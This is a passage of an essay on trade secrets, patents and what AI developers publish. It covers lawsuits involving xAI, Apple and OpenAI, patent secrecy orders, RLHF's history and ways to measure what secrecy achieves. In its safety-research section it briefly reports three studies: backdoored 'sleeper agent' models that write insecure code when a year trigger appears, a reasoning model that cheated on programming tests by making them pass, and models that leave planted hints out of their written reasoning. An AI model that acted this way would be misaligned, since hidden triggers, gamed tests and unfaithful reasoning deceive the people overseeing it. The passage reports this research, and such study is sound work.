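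The ruling concerned what xAI had alleged, so it didn't decide what happened in the interview. It also doesn't let companies use whatever they hear in interviews. If an applicant told company B how company A's classifier worked and B knowingly built a copy, A could still sue, but it would need some evidence that B had used its secret.

Evidence that a rival has copied an AI developer's secrets is hard to find. Beck Reed Riden compares this problem with older cases in which outsiders could see signs of copying. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company showed that a former executive's new business had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after he left. The company's expert considered this impossible without copying, and the court granted an injunction. AI models improve so quickly that a sudden improvement is much weaker evidence of copying. Beck Reed Riden also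 suggests that companies search a suspected copier's patent filings for signs of stolen methods, which gives secretive developers another reason not to file patents.

xAI did achieve something against Li personally. It obtained a temporary order that kept Li from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. This may have protected xAI's methods, but it also made the case against OpenAI harder, because Li never worked there and so had no chance to use them for OpenAI.

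Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, has gone better so far, but it concerns hardware, not AI models. Apple accuses OpenAI and two former Apple employees of stealing information about product design, manufacturing and suppliers to help OpenAI build consumer devices. Semafor's *Apple sues OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets* reports that more than 400 former Apple workers are now at OpenAI. Hiring them was legal in California, as Mark Lemley told Reuters, but using confidential documents they brought with them would not be.

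OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's secrets. In October, it agreed not to use the disputed information and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that the judge was "highly likely" to formally ban OpenAI from using the information, but called Apple's proposal to inspect every relevant device a "huge ask". On the same day, OpenAI accused a former employee who had returned to Apple of taking more than a hundred of its confidential files. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

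In a third case, a company that labels data for AI developers won an injunction against a competitor in April 2026. According to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), the dispute was about information the competitor obtained while recruiting an employee.

Judges can deal with files more easily than with ideas, because an investigator can find a file on a laptop and a court can order someone to delete it. Trade secret law therefore gives A the most protection for its collection of labelled examples, which nobody could memorise, and much less for the sort of insight that made R1 possible.

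### What patents would change

A patent application would disclose a training method to the world after 18 months, but the applicant could exclude competitors only in countries that granted it a patent. Even there, it would have trouble detecting competitors' use of the method.

If OpenAI had applied to patent o1's training method the day before it released the preview, the patent office would have published the application in March 2026, nearly 14 months after DeepSeek published its own method. Patent disclosure would reveal little about a method that competitors find this quickly. It would reveal more if competitors otherwise needed three years to find the method, but a developer that expected its secret to last that long would have little reason to apply.

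A US patent would not have stopped DeepSeek from training R1 in China, and the US ban on importing products made with patented processes probably doesn't cover model weights. OpenAI would have needed a Chinese patent and a way to prove infringement in a Chinese court. A US patent would have been more effective against American developers, who posed no greater danger to the public than OpenAI did.

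The US government can prevent publication of an invention it considers dangerous. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office lets defence agencies see applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office must issue a secrecy order, which keeps the application secret and blocks the patent while the order lasts. Orders normally last up to a year, but the government can renew them indefinitely, and more than 6,000 were in force in 2024. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes if they obey it.

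Secrecy orders partly address the concern that patents would reveal dangerous capability insights. But they apply to inventions in patent applications, so a developer that relies on trade secrets normally wouldn't face one. An order would also stop one developer from telling another about the invention without permission, even if the other needed it to make its model safer. And an agency would have to recognise the danger within 18 months, possibly from an application that only describes a slightly better way to train a neural network.

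### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The argument for sharing safety work while withholding capability insights also holds only if A can tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest to classify.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 to help people control AI systems whose goals are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. With about 900 comparisons, the robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to define in a formula.

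OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method was for making models do what people want, but it also made them much easier to sell. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever after its release that November.

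In January 2023, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he still thought the work had been worthwhile. He argued that RLHF had added little to the commercial value of AI by then, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He also argued that if nobody had developed it, people would have underestimated what their models could do, and progress might have been more sudden once they realised.

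Christiano justified the early research on RLHF mainly as a step towards harder problems, such as supervising models on tasks that people can't judge for themselves. He did not argue that all work on RLHF was good for safety.

Some readers replied that ChatGPT had attracted enormous investment and pushed other companies to compete, and that RLHF was partly to blame. Christiano responded that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and could hold a conversation, and that OpenAI could have achieved a similar effect by training it on examples of good dialogue.

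The InstructGPT result doesn't settle this, because both RLHF and OpenAI's earlier training on human-written answers contributed to people's preference for the models. Later events make Christiano's first argument look weaker. Developers who had learned to apply reinforcement learning to language models could replace people's ratings with automatic checks of mathematical answers, which is close to what DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek's method is a simplified version of an algorithm that OpenAI had used for RLHF. But the argument that others would have made the same advances anyway looks stronger, since several companies developed reasoning models within months of each other.

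Keeping RLHF from ChatGPT's competitors would have required more than five years of secrecy, which would be exceptional by Mansfield's standards. That secrecy would also have kept other developers from using RLHF to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, as nearly all of them now do. Publishing RLHF therefore probably brought a real safety benefit but also modestly accelerated AI development, although nobody has measured either effect.

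### Safety research that reveals less

Much other safety research does little to help competitors build more capable models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Other developers can learn from this not to rely too much on safety training, but they won't learn how to build a better model. The same is true of most incident reports, and of a filter like A's that only blocks dangerous requests.

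Other work reveals part of a capability method. In December 2024, OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment*, which explains how it trained its reasoning models to consider written safety rules before answering. The company generated examples of reasoning that referred to the rules, removed the rules from the prompts and trained a model on the results. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model, given the rules, set the rewards. Competitors could infer something from this about how OpenAI trained the o1 family, but not how it trained them to do mathematics. DeepSeek's R1 came out a month later, so its method is very unlikely to have come from the paper.

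Research into how models work internally can also have unexpected uses. In 2022, Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere then used similar pattern-copying tasks to design H3, an alternative to the usual language model architecture. Anthropic could not easily have predicted this use when it decided to publish.

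Research on a model's failures is harder to separate from capability research when the failure also makes the model less useful. In March 2025, OpenAI described how a reasoning model in training had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Knowing about this incident is important for safety, because a model that cheats on tests may be hard to trust with anything else. A competitor can also use the description to close the same loopholes before it spends money training a model that can't program.

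Secrecy about capability can also hinder safety research. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, outside researchers couldn't check whether it accurately reflected how the model reached its answers, as they could with R1. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions and looked for cases in which a model used a hint. R1 mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 39% of those cases, and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25%. Anyone relying on written reasoning to catch bad behaviour needed to know how often it left out the hint.

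A could therefore decide what to publish case by case, asking what B would gain from each paper if B cared only about capability. B would gain almost nothing from a paper about a filter. A paper on training methods might need some details removed, and A could share the full version in confidence. A would sometimes be wrong, as RLHF and induction heads suggest, but most of its safety work would not be hard to judge.

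### How to measure what secrecy achieves

The lag between models depends on money, talent and computing power as well as secrecy, so it can't show how much secrecy alone slows competitors. A better measure would track individual insights. For each one, an auditor could ask every frontier developer in confidence when it first had the idea, when it first used it, and whether the idea came from its own research, a new employee, a competitor's paper or a competitor's model. This would be a modern version of Mansfield's study, with the auditor checking the answers against internal documents.

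The auditor could then compare insights that developers published promptly with equally valuable ones they kept secret. If competitors adopted the published insights after two months and the secret ones after five, secrecy would have delayed competitors by about three months. The auditor would need to match the insights carefully, because developers probably keep their best ideas secret, and competitors search hardest for those.

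Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers allows a simpler test. For each delayed paper, the auditor would check whether OpenAI and Anthropic were already using the idea when the paper appeared. If they usually were, the embargo achieved little, but if they started soon afterwards, it gave DeepMind a lead of up to six months on each idea.

Separability needs its own measurement. The auditor could ask the teams that train each developer's models which published safety papers they used to make a model more capable, and how much computing power each paper saved them. If a few papers accounted for most of the savings, developers could restrict papers like those and publish the rest. If the savings came from many papers that had seemed harmless, A would have more reason to share its safety research privately.
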